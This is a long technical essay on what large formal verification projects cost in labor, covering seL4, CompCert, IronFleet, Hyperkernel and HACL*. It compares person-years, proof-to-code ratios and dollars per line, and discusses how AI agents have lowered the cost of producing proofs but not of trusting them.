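# The labor cost of large formal verification projects and what AI has done to it

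## What a formally verified system consists of and how its cost is counted

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program does what a written statement requires of it. Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and gives information only about those. *seL4*, the paper on a verified operating-system kernel of that name, illustrates the difference with a program that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, (4, 2) and (8, 16), run every line and take every branch, yet the program still divides by zero on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A proof has to cover every pair of integers, so anyone attempting one would immediately find the division by zero.

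*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces proofs of program correctness back to 1949 and the software for writing them to the early 1970s. The method stayed rare because it took so much labor. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts this at half a person-day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. He makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. Language models now write them too, and part of the work has become much cheaper. Breaking a verified program into its components helps identify which part.

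### The parts, on a very small example

Take a function that receives two integers, a and b, and returns the larger. The program is one line: if a > b, return a; otherwise return b. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, here a condition on the result c:

c ≥ a, and c ≥ b, and (c = a or c = b)

A function's specification usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. The line above is a postcondition. The precondition is empty because the function accepts any two integers, whereas a function that picks the largest element of a list has the precondition that the list is not empty. A program has functional correctness if it behaves exactly as specified for every permitted input.

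The proof has two cases, one for each branch of the program, and together they cover every input. If a > b, the program returns a, so c = a. This proves the first and last parts of the specification, and c ≥ b follows because a > b. Otherwise, b ≥ a and the program returns b, so the same argument works with a and b swapped.

In a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person types this argument as a proof script that splits on whether a > b, then in each half substitutes the value of c and finishes by arithmetic. The assistant turns the script into elementary logical steps, and its proof checker, a small trusted core, accepts or rejects them. The seL4 team estimate that someone could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. The checker's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the script. Kleppmann bases his case for AI proof writing on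 this, since a model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The checker doesn't catch a bad specification, though. If the condition above lost its last part and required only c ≥ a and c ≥ b, the right program would still pass, but so would one that returns |a| + |b|. *Accurate Programming* (Taha, Gaspes and Page, 2011) gives a subtler example called mad_max, which returns 43 when both inputs are 42 and the correct answer otherwise. Random tests could miss that error for a long time. If the condition kept only its last part, a program that returns the smaller number would pass.

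*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) calls a postcondition full if it accepts every output of a correct program and rejects every wrong output, and partial if it lets some wrong outputs through. Language models write partial ones too. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models write specifications, called for pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that rules out only pairs of even numbers, so (3, 6) passes. The extreme case is a vacuous proof, which is valid but proves a statement too weak, or too badly connected to the program, to guarantee what its authors intended.

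Even with a full specification, some assumptions must be taken on trust. The proof above treats a and b as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, while a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. This difference doesn't matter when a program only returns one of two stored numbers, but it can when the program adds them. Taha and colleagues add up the whole numbers to 65,536 with an obviously correct loop and get −2,147,450,880. A proof about unlimited integers would be valid, but it would not describe the program that runs.

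The trusted base is everything that must be right before a proof can be relied on: the specification, the mathematical model of the programming language or machine, and the checker. The list is longer for a real system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and the correct behavior of any device that writes to memory directly. The same page advises worrying about these assumptions before worrying about the proof checker, and the sum that came out negative illustrates why.

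### Writing the proof, or annotating the code

Many verification tools do not use a proof script. In Dafny, F* and Verus (an extension of the language Rust), developers write specifications as annotations on the code, and the tool passes the proof to an SMT solver, a program that automatically settles many logical formulas. In Verus, according to *What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025), the solver looks for argument values that satisfy the precondition but make the postcondition fail. If none exist, the proof is finished. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the only annotation the developer writes is the postcondition.

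Loops require more work from the developer. Suppose a function must find the largest number in a list by walking along it and remembering the largest number so far. The solver cannot go through lists of every length, so the developer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each pass. Here, the invariant is that the remembered number occurs in the part of the list already visited and that nothing in that part exceeds it. Bigger programs also need lemmas, which are auxiliary facts with their own proofs, and assertions in the middle of the code that give the solver intermediate steps.

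Some of these assertions are baffling to write. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) gives an example in which Dafny accepts that a subset A is smaller than the set B containing it only after the developer asserts that removing B's elements from A leaves nothing. When a check fails, either the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint, and it can be difficult to tell which, according to the official Dafny tutorial.

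People using a proof assistant spend their labor on the steps of the argument, while people using a solver spend it on invariants and on arranging the code and its annotations so that the solver can complete the proof. The work of using a solver may still be substantial. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners and analyzed 29 of the interviews. Twelve people named the proving itself among the hardest parts; nine of them used automated tools and four used proof assistants, with some overlap. The sample had far more users of automated tools, so these counts are weak evidence about which kind is harder, but they do show that automation had not removed the problem. For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (2025), Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and likewise attributed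 the scarce use of such tools to the effort they take.

Solvers also enlarge the trusted base. A proof assistant can use any software to search for a proof, because a small checker verifies the result. Dafny's users have to trust the solver and the translation of their code into its formulas. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark covering Dafny, Verus and Lean, cites this trade-off as a reason to keep working on proof assistants even where Dafny gets better results.

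### What someone has to pay for

The cost of a verification project has seven parts: design for verification, the specification, models of the language or machine, proof libraries and tools, the proof itself, review, and proof maintenance. Published totals often include only some of these.

Design comes first because some programs are much easier to prove things about than others. The seL4 team disabled interrupts during most kernel execution, which spared them most reasoning about concurrency. Five of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed had rewritten existing code to complete a proof.

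Writing the specification takes longer than the example of two numbers suggests. One interviewee in that study called getting the intent out of people's heads "the bottleneck". In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an AI agent build a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) and prove it correct. The solver's task is easy to state, but the main invariant ran to about 50 lines, and Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, got it wrong at first.

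The proof also needs a model, a mathematical account of what each statement or machine instruction does, which projects can borrow. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used an existing model of RISC-V processors for their proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system, but had to write the models of shared memory and devices themselves. They then ran 77 tests against two hardware designs and an emulator and found 35 discrepancies. A proof cannot reveal such errors because it assumes the model is correct.

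Work on libraries and tools is the easiest part of a project's total cost to overlook. It took about 9 of seL4's 20 person-years, and later projects could reuse the results. *VeriBase* (2026) describes an automated way to build libraries of theorems for Lean. Its general library cost about $431 in model fees, including failed attempts, but expert review and upkeep will add to that.

When most people talk about the cost of verification, they mean the proof itself. Jain and colleagues recorded eight experts working on small tasks and found that those using Verus, who received a finished program, spent around 60 percent of their time on invariants and other proof code. Six of the eight maintain or design the languages they used, and a session lasted about 90 minutes, so the figure leaves out most of the other items in this section. With AI, the proof can make up an even larger share of the cost.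 Spiwack roughly estimates that generating his proofs cost about 100 times as much as generating the program.

Review means that a person reads the specification and the final theorem and confirms that they express what was intended. This step is easy to put off. *EconCSLib* (2026), an AI-written Lean library of results from economics papers, had reached 986,391 lines by July 2026, with a log of tokens and credits, but people had hardly begun checking that its formal statements match the papers. *EconCSLib* describes this check as the expensive part.

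Proof maintenance is the repair of proofs after the program, the specification or the tools change. Twelve of the 29 practitioners raised it, although the interview script had no question about it. Eight complained of instability, where a slight change to a definition breaks proofs that seem unrelated to it.

### The units

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Person-year | The work of one full-time person for one year | Skill, pay, computing costs |
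| Lines of proof | The length of the proof scripts, often with specifications and libraries mixed in | Difficulty; failed attempts that nobody kept |
| Proof-to-code ratio | Lines of proof script divided by lines of verified program code | How hard the code is, how strong the specification is |
| Dollars per line | Money spent divided by lines of verified program code | Whatever nobody billed, usually the researchers' own time |
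| Model hours | Running time of the AI agents, added up over parallel sessions | Human hours, calendar time |
| Tokens | The word fragments that a model reads and writes | Price, which varies with the model and the kind of token |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich published figures for most of these measures for the xv6 project. The work took 102 days. Their agents ran for a total of 2,153 hours, or 1,272 hours of elapsed time because sessions overlapped, and spent a substantial part of that time waiting for Rocq. The agents wrote 235.3 million tokens and read 174.3 billion, nearly all from a cache. Such totals are hard to convert into money because different types of token have different prices. On the OpenAI price list used for EconCSLib, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh input token, and an output token costs six times as much as a fresh input token.

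The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or under 46 cents for each of the 6,657 lines of kernel code. That excludes rented computers and the time of two expert researchers, who typed 6,058 prompts. If they did nothing else for 102 days, their time amounts to a little over half a person-year, which at any plausible salary would cost far more than the subscriptions. The proof-to-code ratio is also unstable. It is about 240 counting all the Rocq text and 109 counting only the hand-directed part about the kernel, and an agent later moved everything to Lean in about half as many lines.

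With AI agents, the unit used to count cost can change which option is cheaper. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents write and prove whole software repositories. GPT-5.5 cost $1.21 per proved specification at its highest effort setting and $0.53 at medium effort. Per finished repository, it cost $106 at the highest setting and $464 at medium, because the medium-effort runs proved easy specifications but rarely finished a repository. Cost per finished repository is the relevant measure for someone who needs a whole system verified.

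A lower figure in any of these units may therefore reflect a saving on one item while the others cost as much as before. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an engineer's account of designing a chip with many AI agents, reports that AI has reduced the cost of producing candidate proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the cost of trusting them. That is one person's experience, and the savings may fall elsewhere in larger projects.

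## seL4 and CompCert, the first large projects, 2004–2014

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the minimum, around 10,000 lines of code, with device drivers and other services running outside it as ordinary programs. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales designed a microkernel called seL4, aiming to prove it correct. After a pilot project, they worked on the kernel and its proof from April 2005 to July 2009. Over roughly the same years, Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, wrote and verified CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language.

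### From the specification to the C code

The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each level behaves only in ways the level above it allows. *seL4* illustrates this with the scheduler, the code that chooses which thread (a running activity) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may choose any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search the queues of waiting threads from the highest priority down and take the first one that can run. The C code implements this search with pointers, arrays and packed bits.

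seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines of Isabelle. The executable specification is 13,000 lines, which a tool translated from a 5,700-line Haskell prototype. The 8,700 lines of C become 15,000 lines when imported into Isabelle, so the abstract specification is about a third as long as the program in the same notation.

A lower level refines a higher one if it never does anything that the higher level forbids. A scheduler that always picks the ready thread with the highest priority refines one that may pick any ready thread, but not vice versa. To prove refinement for runs of any length, the team defined a relation R between states of the lower level and states of the upper one, then reasoned about single steps. They had to show that if R pairs a lower state s with an upper state σ, and the lower level can move from s to s′, then the upper level can move from σ to some σ′ that R pairs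 with s′. They proved this between the executable and the abstract specification, and again between the C code and the executable specification, so the C code refines the abstract specification. Their model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem holds even if those programs are malicious.

Most of the labor went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every system call must preserve. The team proved about 155 of them. One concerns capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object in memory and carry the right to use it. Every live object must have a capability at the proper place in a particular tree. With this and related invariants, the kernel can check whether anything still refers to a block of memory by quickly comparing pointers instead of searching the whole system. This shortcut saves running time, but it added to the proof work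 because the team had to show that no kernel operation, even an unrelated one, breaks the invariant. Invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement, and the step-by-step correspondence took the other 20 percent. A team at UCLA that tried to verify a secure version of Unix in the late 1970s also found that invariants dominated the work. They spent five person-years and finished 90 percent of their specification but only 20 percent of the proofs.

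The theorem rules out crashes, null pointer accesses, buffer overflows and endless loops inside the kernel, provided its assumptions hold. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, startup code and hardware were correct, and that the hardware's caches were handled correctly. It covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the startup code. The team argued only informally that the kernel's own view of virtual memory stays consistent. By 2014 the team no longer had to trust the compiler, because it had used a second proof assistant and two SMT solvers to prove that the binary matches the C code. It still trusts the assembly code, startup code and hardware.

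Sixteen bugs in the C code came to light when students used the kernel and the team began porting it to another processor. The second refinement uncovered 144 more. Most of these were typos or misreadings of the executable specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with NULL instead of 0xFF, the value the controller uses to signal "no interrupt". The first refinement had exposed deeper mistakes and led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, around half of them because of errors in algorithms or design. Because the first 16 bugs were found through ordinary use and early testing, comparing them with the 144 gives only weak evidence of what a serious test campaign would have missed.

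### What the effort figures include

Published totals for seL4 are between 11 and 25 person-years. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) itemizes the effort, and its breakdown explains most of that range.

Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The C code took about two months of that because the developers had already worked out the design in the Haskell prototype. The total was less than the roughly 6 person-years spent on Pistachio, an earlier microkernel without any proof, and less than the 4 person-years estimated for seL4 by SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from line counts. The abstract specification took 4 person-months, and the executable specification took another 3, mostly to set up the translator. The first refinement took 8 person-years and the second took 3. Frameworks, proof tools and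 libraries took another 9 person-years.

By this count, the abstract specification took less than 2 percent of the total effort, but that figure understates the work of specifying. The team made those 300 changes to the specification during the first refinement, so much of the work of getting it right is counted in the 8 person-years for that proof.

The figure of 11 person-years covers only the two refinements. Adding the specifications and tools brings it to 20.5, which people usually round to 20, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010), Klein counted about 12 person-years for verifying the kernel, close to the 11.5 that the 2014 account gives for refinements and specifications together. He put the whole project at around 25, including exploratory work and models that the team didn't use in the final proof. *Proof Statistics*,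 a summary page by the Trustworthy Systems group, also gives 25 but includes the kernel's design and implementation. If the 25 does include the kernel, the exploratory work took a little over 2 person-years. Toby (2015), a NICTA researcher posting on the seL4 mailing list, described 25 as the raw number that people quoted around 2012 and recommended the 2014 account instead.

The team counted each contributor's effort week by week only for some later proofs, and they call their other figures rough and conservative estimates. For two security proofs, the weekly count was lower than the earlier estimate, so the figure of 20.5 person-years may be somewhat high.

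Those later proofs added about 8.5 person-years by 2014. One of them, a proof of integrity, shows that no program can change data without permission and took only 7.4 person-months. Because the C code refines the abstract specification, the team could prove integrity for the specification and transfer the result to the code. They estimate that a direct proof about the C would have taken about ten times as long. Confidentiality was harder to transfer and took 40.7 person-months, half of them spent changing the scheduler and the specification and updating the old proofs to match.

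The effort needed to verify a change to the kernel varied widely, depending on which invariants the change affected. One small optimization took a day to write, and one person verified it in two or three days. A new system call that bundled several existing ones also took a day to build, and adjusting the proof took less than a quarter of a person-month. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. A new kind of single-use capability for replying to messages touched less than 5 percent of the code but broke basic invariants about how capabilities behave. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort.

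### Dollars per line and the price of certification

Klein and colleagues put the cost of their 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of C, which works out to about $139,000 per person-year and $3.1 million in total. Klein's 2010 figure, $700 per line for 25 person-years, works out to about $244,000 per person-year. Overheads or exchange rates might explain the gap. Because dollar figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable, the table below applies both rates to every total.

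| Person-years | What the figure covers | Person-years per 1,000 lines of C | Dollars per line, 2014 rate | Dollars per line, 2010 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The two refinement proofs | 1.3 | $175 | $308 |
| 12 | Verification of the kernel as Klein counted it in 2010 | 1.4 | $191 | $336 |
| 20.5 | Refinements, specifications, tools and libraries | 2.4 | $327 | $574 |
| 22.7 | All of that plus building the kernel | 2.6 | $362 | $636 |
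| 25 | The early total, with exploratory work | 2.9 | $399 | $700 |
| 8 | The team's estimate for a second kernel, including building it | 0.9 | $127 | $224 |

The team likes to compare seL4's cost with costs under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products at seven levels of assurance. An industry rule of thumb puts the sixth level at $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a kernel the size of seL4. (The team's original 2009 paper printed $10,000 per line, a typo that Klein and colleagues later corrected.) seL4 cost less under any of the accounts above. Even 25 person-years at the higher rate, divided by only the 7,500 lines that the proof covers, gives about $810 per line.

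The $1,000 benchmark is less reliable than the $362 calculated for seL4. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by seL4 co-author Gernot Heiser, describes the $1,000 as an estimate that the vendor Green Hills made for its own microkernel some ten years earlier. That estimate included evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figure leaves out. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair" for this reason, and also because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties rather than functional correctness. But he argues that verification is the most expensive part of the process.

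The seL4 team did, however, get stronger evidence about the program for less money, because its proof reaches the code itself. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, point out that the sixth level requires only semi-formal models of the design and an informal link to the code, and that the seventh requires formal proof only down to a low-level design. This doesn't show that a verified kernel with a certificate would also be cheaper, and CompCert's history suggests it might not be. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for an avionics computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft, which let developers claim certification credit for using it on critical avionics software for the first time. The qualification, described in the announcement as "a huge effort", came many years after the proof.

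Potts and colleagues also give the range of $200 to $400 per line that has become a common summary of the cost. They wrote with members of the NICTA team for General Dynamics, which planned to put seL4 into products. The upper end reflects the $362 per line that the team spent. They present this as the cost of the correctness proof, but it also covers building the kernel. They add $78 per line for the security proofs. The lower end is a forecast that a similar effort would cost half as much. Heiser's post gives "less than $400", excluding one-off investments in tools. This conflicts with the 2014 account, where the $362 includes all 9 person-years spent on tools. Without the tools, the same calculation gives about $220.

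Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would take 8 person-years, twice the SLOCCount estimate for a kernel with no assurance. They concluded that halving the effort of verification once more would make verified software competitive "under all circumstances", at least at this scale. Both figures are forecasts. The effort they actually spent was nearly six times the SLOCCount estimate, and in 2010 Klein judged that the approach did not suit casual software development.

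### What CompCert's authors proved

The seL4 team had to trust their compiler in 2009. Anyone who proves a program correct in its source language has the same problem, because a compiler bug can turn correct source code into a faulty executable. *Formal certification of a compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2006) presented a proof for the half of CompCert that translates a simple intermediate language into PowerPC assembly code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) extended the proof to the whole translation from a large subset of C to assembly, which takes 14 passes through eight intermediate languages.

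A compiler has a short specification, semantic preservation: the compiled program must behave as the source program prescribes. Write S ⇓ B for "program S runs with observable behavior B". A behavior records the program's input and output and whether it terminates, runs forever or goes wrong, for instance by reading past the end of an array. It would be natural to demand that source and compiled program have exactly the same behaviors, but that is too strict. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimizing compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then works where the source would have failed. Leroy therefore proved the following for every source program S, every compiled program C and every behavior B other than going wrong:

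if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

The condition Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted S and produced C. Leroy noted that a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the theorem, and he left it to ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts useful programs. The theorem depends on models of C and PowerPC, and Leroy considered their accuracy perhaps the most delicate part of what still had to be trusted.

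The proof handles each pass separately, using the same kind of step-by-step simulation as in seL4. The register allocation pass assigns a program's temporary variables to the processor's few registers. Two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. The relation between the program before and after this pass requires each variable's value to match its register only while the program may still read that variable.

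Finding a good allocation is the hard part, and Leroy avoided having to verify the code that does it. That code proposes an allocation, and a small verified checker rejects any wrong one. *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (Leroy, 2014) compares several ways to verify this pass. The version with the checker took 2,600 lines, a fully verified allocator took 12,000, and a more general checker that can check the output of any allocator took 800. With either checker, compilation may fail if the unverified code makes a mistake, but no wrong allocation gets through.

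| Published | Lines of Rocq | Person-years | How the lines divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 42,000 | about 3 | 14% compiler code, 10% semantics of the languages, 76% proof |
| 2011 | 50,000 | 4 | No split |
| 2014 | 100,000 | 6 | 15% compiler code, 8% semantics, 17% statements to prove, 54% proof scripts, 7% other |

The middle row comes from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). Leroy stresses that he and his colleagues wrote the compiler from scratch along with its proof. He also quotes the Csmith developers, whose tool tests compilers with random C programs. They had reported more than 325 bugs in other compilers, and every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code at some point. They used six years of processor time to test the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no case where it silently produced wrong code.

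### Why CompCert cost less per line

The 2009 version of CompCert contained about 5,900 lines of compiler code and took roughly 0.5 person-years per 1,000 lines, including writing the compiler. By 2014 the figure was 0.4. For seL4 it was 2.6, or 1.6 excluding work on the tools. seL4 therefore took three to six times as much labor per line as CompCert, and had roughly 20 lines of proof per line of program, compared with about five for CompCert. Leroy equates CompCert's 15,000 lines of source in 2014 with about 60,000 lines of Java, so adjusting for how much functionality each line provides would widen the gap.

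Much of the difference comes from the language. Rocq contains a small functional programming language, in which a program is a mathematical function that computes a result from its arguments and changes nothing else. Leroy wrote the verified passes in it, so he could state theorems directly about the compiler and prove them by induction and simplifying equations. He did not need a program logic, the additional set of rules used to prove what a program written in an ordinary language does.

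The seL4 team had to build that layer for C. They modeled memory as raw bytes, defined how each type of data is stored in those bytes, and proved that the pointer was valid at every pointer access. To make this possible, they also had to restrict the kernel's code, for example by banning function calls through pointers. Because any C function can write to shared memory, whenever they relied on a list being intact, they had to prove that no code in the kernel could have broken it. CompCert's data structures avoid this problem, since an update creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged.

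The seL4 project partly tests this explanation, because its first refinement ended at a model derived from Haskell. Heiser estimates that stopping there would have saved about a third of the proof effort. His group later wrote a file system in Cogent, a functional language whose compiler produces C together with a proof that the C is correct. They verified two of its operations at 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the two operations totaled only 500 lines, and Heiser attributes part of the saving to the file system being more modular than a microkernel.

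Modularity also confounds the comparison with CompCert. A compiler splits naturally into passes, and each of CompCert's took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Rocq to specify and prove. seL4's parts depend heavily on one another, and Klein says that microkernels typically lack the modularity and internal abstractions that help verification scale. Nobody wrote the same program in both languages, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of the gap comes from the language and how much from the kind of program.

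Writing a program inside the proof assistant also adds to the trusted base. Before CompCert can run, Rocq translates it into the language Caml, so users have to trust the translation, the Caml compiler and its runtime system. That is acceptable for a compiler, which runs on a developer's machine. The seL4 team decided against running their kernel in Haskell because Haskell's runtime is much larger than seL4 and pauses to reclaim memory, which a real-time system can't tolerate.

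### What a second project would not pay for

The 9 person-years spent on reusable tools and libraries for seL4 produced, among other things, the memory model, a program that translates C into Isabelle and the framework for refinement proofs. The exploratory models in the 25-person-year total would also be subtracted. CompCert's reusable parts include the definitions of C and of assembly languages, the memory model, the theory of machine integers and a general solver for analyzing how data flows through a program. Leroy published no person-years for these parts, so nobody can subtract their labor as precisely. Neither project's total includes the labor of building Isabelle or Rocq, which already existed.

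The seL4 team expected to save labor on a similar new kernel, beyond what reusing the tools would save. They estimated that its proof would take 6 person-years, down from 20.5, and that building it would take about 2 more. Klein's estimate was "10, maybe 8", assuming the same team did the work. A new team would first have to learn both the method and the tools. The later proofs of seL4 for other processors don't test the estimate, since they start from the existing kernel and its proof.

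The estimate is also more optimistic than it looks. Tools and libraries can be reused, but a new kernel has its own data structures, so it needs its own invariants. In seL4's first refinement, work on invariants took 80 percent of 8 person-years, or about 6.4 person-years, which is more than the 6 the team estimated for an entire second proof.

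## Verification in industry and with automated solvers, 2009–2025

The seL4 team's forecast of 8 person-years for a second kernel assumed the same method and mostly the same people. Other teams tried to save labor by changing the method. They left the routine steps of a proof to SMT solvers, excluded program features that solvers handle badly, and wrote proofs that each covered many programs. Railway engineers in Paris had been doing some of this since the 1990s, on programs ten times the size of seL4.

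### IronFleet and the solver's share of the work

A distributed system runs on several machines that communicate over a network, which may delay, lose or duplicate their messages. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of events. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015) verified two such systems at Microsoft Research. IronRSL runs copies of a program on several machines so that the service survives if some of them fail. IronKV is a database that spreads its entries over several machines.

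Both systems have short specifications. IronKV's takes 34 lines and requires the system to behave like a single lookup table. IronRSL's takes 85 lines and requires the system to give the same answers as one machine handling the requests one after another. The team proved safety, meaning that the system never gives a wrong answer, and liveness, meaning that it eventually gives an answer. The liveness proof needs extra assumptions, for example that enough machines keep running and that the network eventually delivers messages within some time limit.

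The team split each proof at a middle layer, an abstract protocol in which a machine reads messages, changes its state and sends messages in one indivisible step. They first proved that the protocol refines the specification. This proof deals with concurrency but can ignore details like memory and the size of integers. Then they proved that the code on each machine refines its part of the protocol, treating the code as an ordinary single-threaded program. Steps on different machines actually overlap in time, so the team also had to argue, partly on paper, that treating them as indivisible does not change the outcome.

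The IronFleet team wrote everything in Dafny, and its solver saved them the most labor on invariants. The seL4 team had to show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant. Dafny's solver checks a machine's possible actions automatically, and the developer adds proof steps only for the cases it cannot prove alone. One lemma about IronRSL covers ten possible actions and all their subcases, yet consists only of a precondition and a postcondition.

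But the team had to guide the solver in ways that proof assistants don't require. No algorithm can settle every formula of the kind Dafny produces, so the solver searches by rules of thumb and runs out of time if it has too many definitions to explore. The team hid definitions until a proof needed them, avoided formulas with "for all" and "there exists" where they could, and modified Dafny to limit how often the solver expands a recursive function.

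The two systems have 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, or 7.7 lines of proof per line of code. The paper gives a ratio of 3.6, which counts only the bottom layer and leaves out the protocol proofs. About 30 percent of the proof concerns liveness, which the seL4 and CompCert teams did not have to prove for a network. Developing the method and building and verifying both systems took about 3.7 person-years. That is 0.7 person-years per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 2.6 for seL4.

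Hawblitzel and colleagues also measured how much work reuse can save. Their first library for converting IronRSL's messages to bytes and back took a person-month. They then spent several more weeks on a general version, after which they needed two hours for the part specific to IronRSL and less for IronKV's.

The savings came with some drawbacks in speed, features and trust. An unverified rival handled up to 2.4 times as many requests as IronRSL. IronRSL can't change its set of machines while running, and neither system can recover after a crash that wipes a machine's memory. Users have to trust Dafny, Microsoft's .NET compiler and runtime, and the whole of Windows. Still, apart from unverified parts like the test client, both systems worked the first time the team ran them.

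### Hyperkernel and an interface without loops

In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) wanted a kernel that a solver could verify without any handwritten proof. They started from xv6, the teaching operating system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich later verified with AI agents, and redesigned its system calls to suit the solver.

Loops were the main obstacle. In Unix, a program refers to its open files by number, and the system call dup gives a file a second number, always the lowest one available. The kernel has to search for that number, and the search gets longer as the table of files grows. In Hyperkernel, the program picks the number and the kernel only checks that it is free. The call then takes a small, fixed number of steps, so the verifier can turn all of it into one formula, and nobody has to find a loop invariant.

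The team moved other loops out of the kernel too. For example, after a process ends, ordinary programs reclaim its memory one page at a time. The team also gave the kernel its own address space, which made pointers easier to reason about, and verified the compiler's intermediate code instead of C, whose rules are harder to model.

The solver checks all 50 handlers for system calls and other events in about 15 minutes. Once the C code for a new system call is written, one of the developers can verify it within an hour if the high-level specification stays the same. On seL4, adjusting the proof for a simple new system call had taken up to a quarter of a person-month.

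It is much less clear that the project as a whole took little labor. The paper reports only that it took "several researchers about a year", mostly spent experimenting with designs and verification techniques. The researchers abandoned two earlier versions of the kernel, one of them in Rust. If "several" means between three people and the paper's seven authors, the kernel took 0.4 to 0.9 person-years per 1,000 lines, about the same as IronFleet. Each additional proof took very little labor with the solver, but most of the project's labor went into finding a design that the solver could handle.

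The design also limits Hyperkernel to one processor core and rules out threads, shared memory pages and Unix file permissions. The proof doesn't cover the startup code or the assembly code that connects the kernel to the hardware, and it doesn't guarantee that every waiting process eventually runs. Nelson and colleagues doubt that the approach would scale to an existing kernel. It wouldn't work for seL4's interface, because revoking a capability can require looping over a structure of any size.

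They also checked which bugs their approach would have prevented. Between January 2016 and July 2017, xv6's maintainers fixed eight bugs of kinds that could in principle affect Hyperkernel. The approach would have prevented five. The other three were in the code that loads programs, which Hyperkernel runs outside the kernel, so they could still occur but couldn't damage the kernel. Eight bugs in a teaching system is a small sample, but unlike most evidence on this question, it comes from bugs that had survived in a mature program.

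The team had written a second, more abstract specification, with statements like "a process can write only to its own pages", and proved that the detailed one satisfies it. Doing so exposed three bugs in the detailed specification. For at least two of them, the C code contained the same mistake, so the solver had found no mismatch between the code and the detailed specification.

### HACL* and proofs that many programs share

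HACL* is a library of cryptographic functions that researchers at INRIA and Microsoft began writing in F*. Cryptography suits verification well because published standards define each function precisely, the code is short, and a tiny error can make it worthless. The specification for the 2017 version was only 801 lines long. The team proved functional correctness, memory safety and secret independence, which means that secret keys never influence which branch the code takes or which memory address it reads. Otherwise, an attacker might learn something about a key by timing the program.

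The hardest proofs concern arithmetic on very large numbers. Curve25519, a common method for agreeing on an encryption key, calculates with whole numbers modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. HACL* stores such a number in five 64-bit pieces that normally use only 51 bits each, so its value is

b₀ + 2⁵¹b₁ + 2¹⁰²b₂ + 2¹⁵³b₃ + 2²⁰⁴b₄

The spare bits let the program add several numbers before it has to carry from one piece to the next. Carrying is slow, so programmers delay it as long as they can, and sometimes they get it wrong. In 2014 Adam Langley, who had written a widely used version of Curve25519, reported that it skipped a necessary reduction modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. He then tried to rule out such errors by proof, but with the tools of the time he could not even verify addition, and he gave up.

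The HACL* team proved operations like addition and multiplication correct once, for any number of pieces and any piece size, as long as no piece overflows. Only the reduction needs a new proof for each modulus. Three algorithms share more than half of their arithmetic code this way. Through the proof, the team also found that Langley's version carried more often than necessary. Removing the extra carries made HACL*'s version about 2 percent faster.

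The developers estimated the labor by type of algorithm. Simple encryption and hash functions took about a person-week each and needed around two lines of proof per line of code. Algorithms that compute with large numbers took several person-months in all and needed up to six lines of proof per line of code. One of them, the signature scheme Ed25519, took three person-weeks even though it reused two earlier proofs. Interfaces that combine finished functions took a few person-days.

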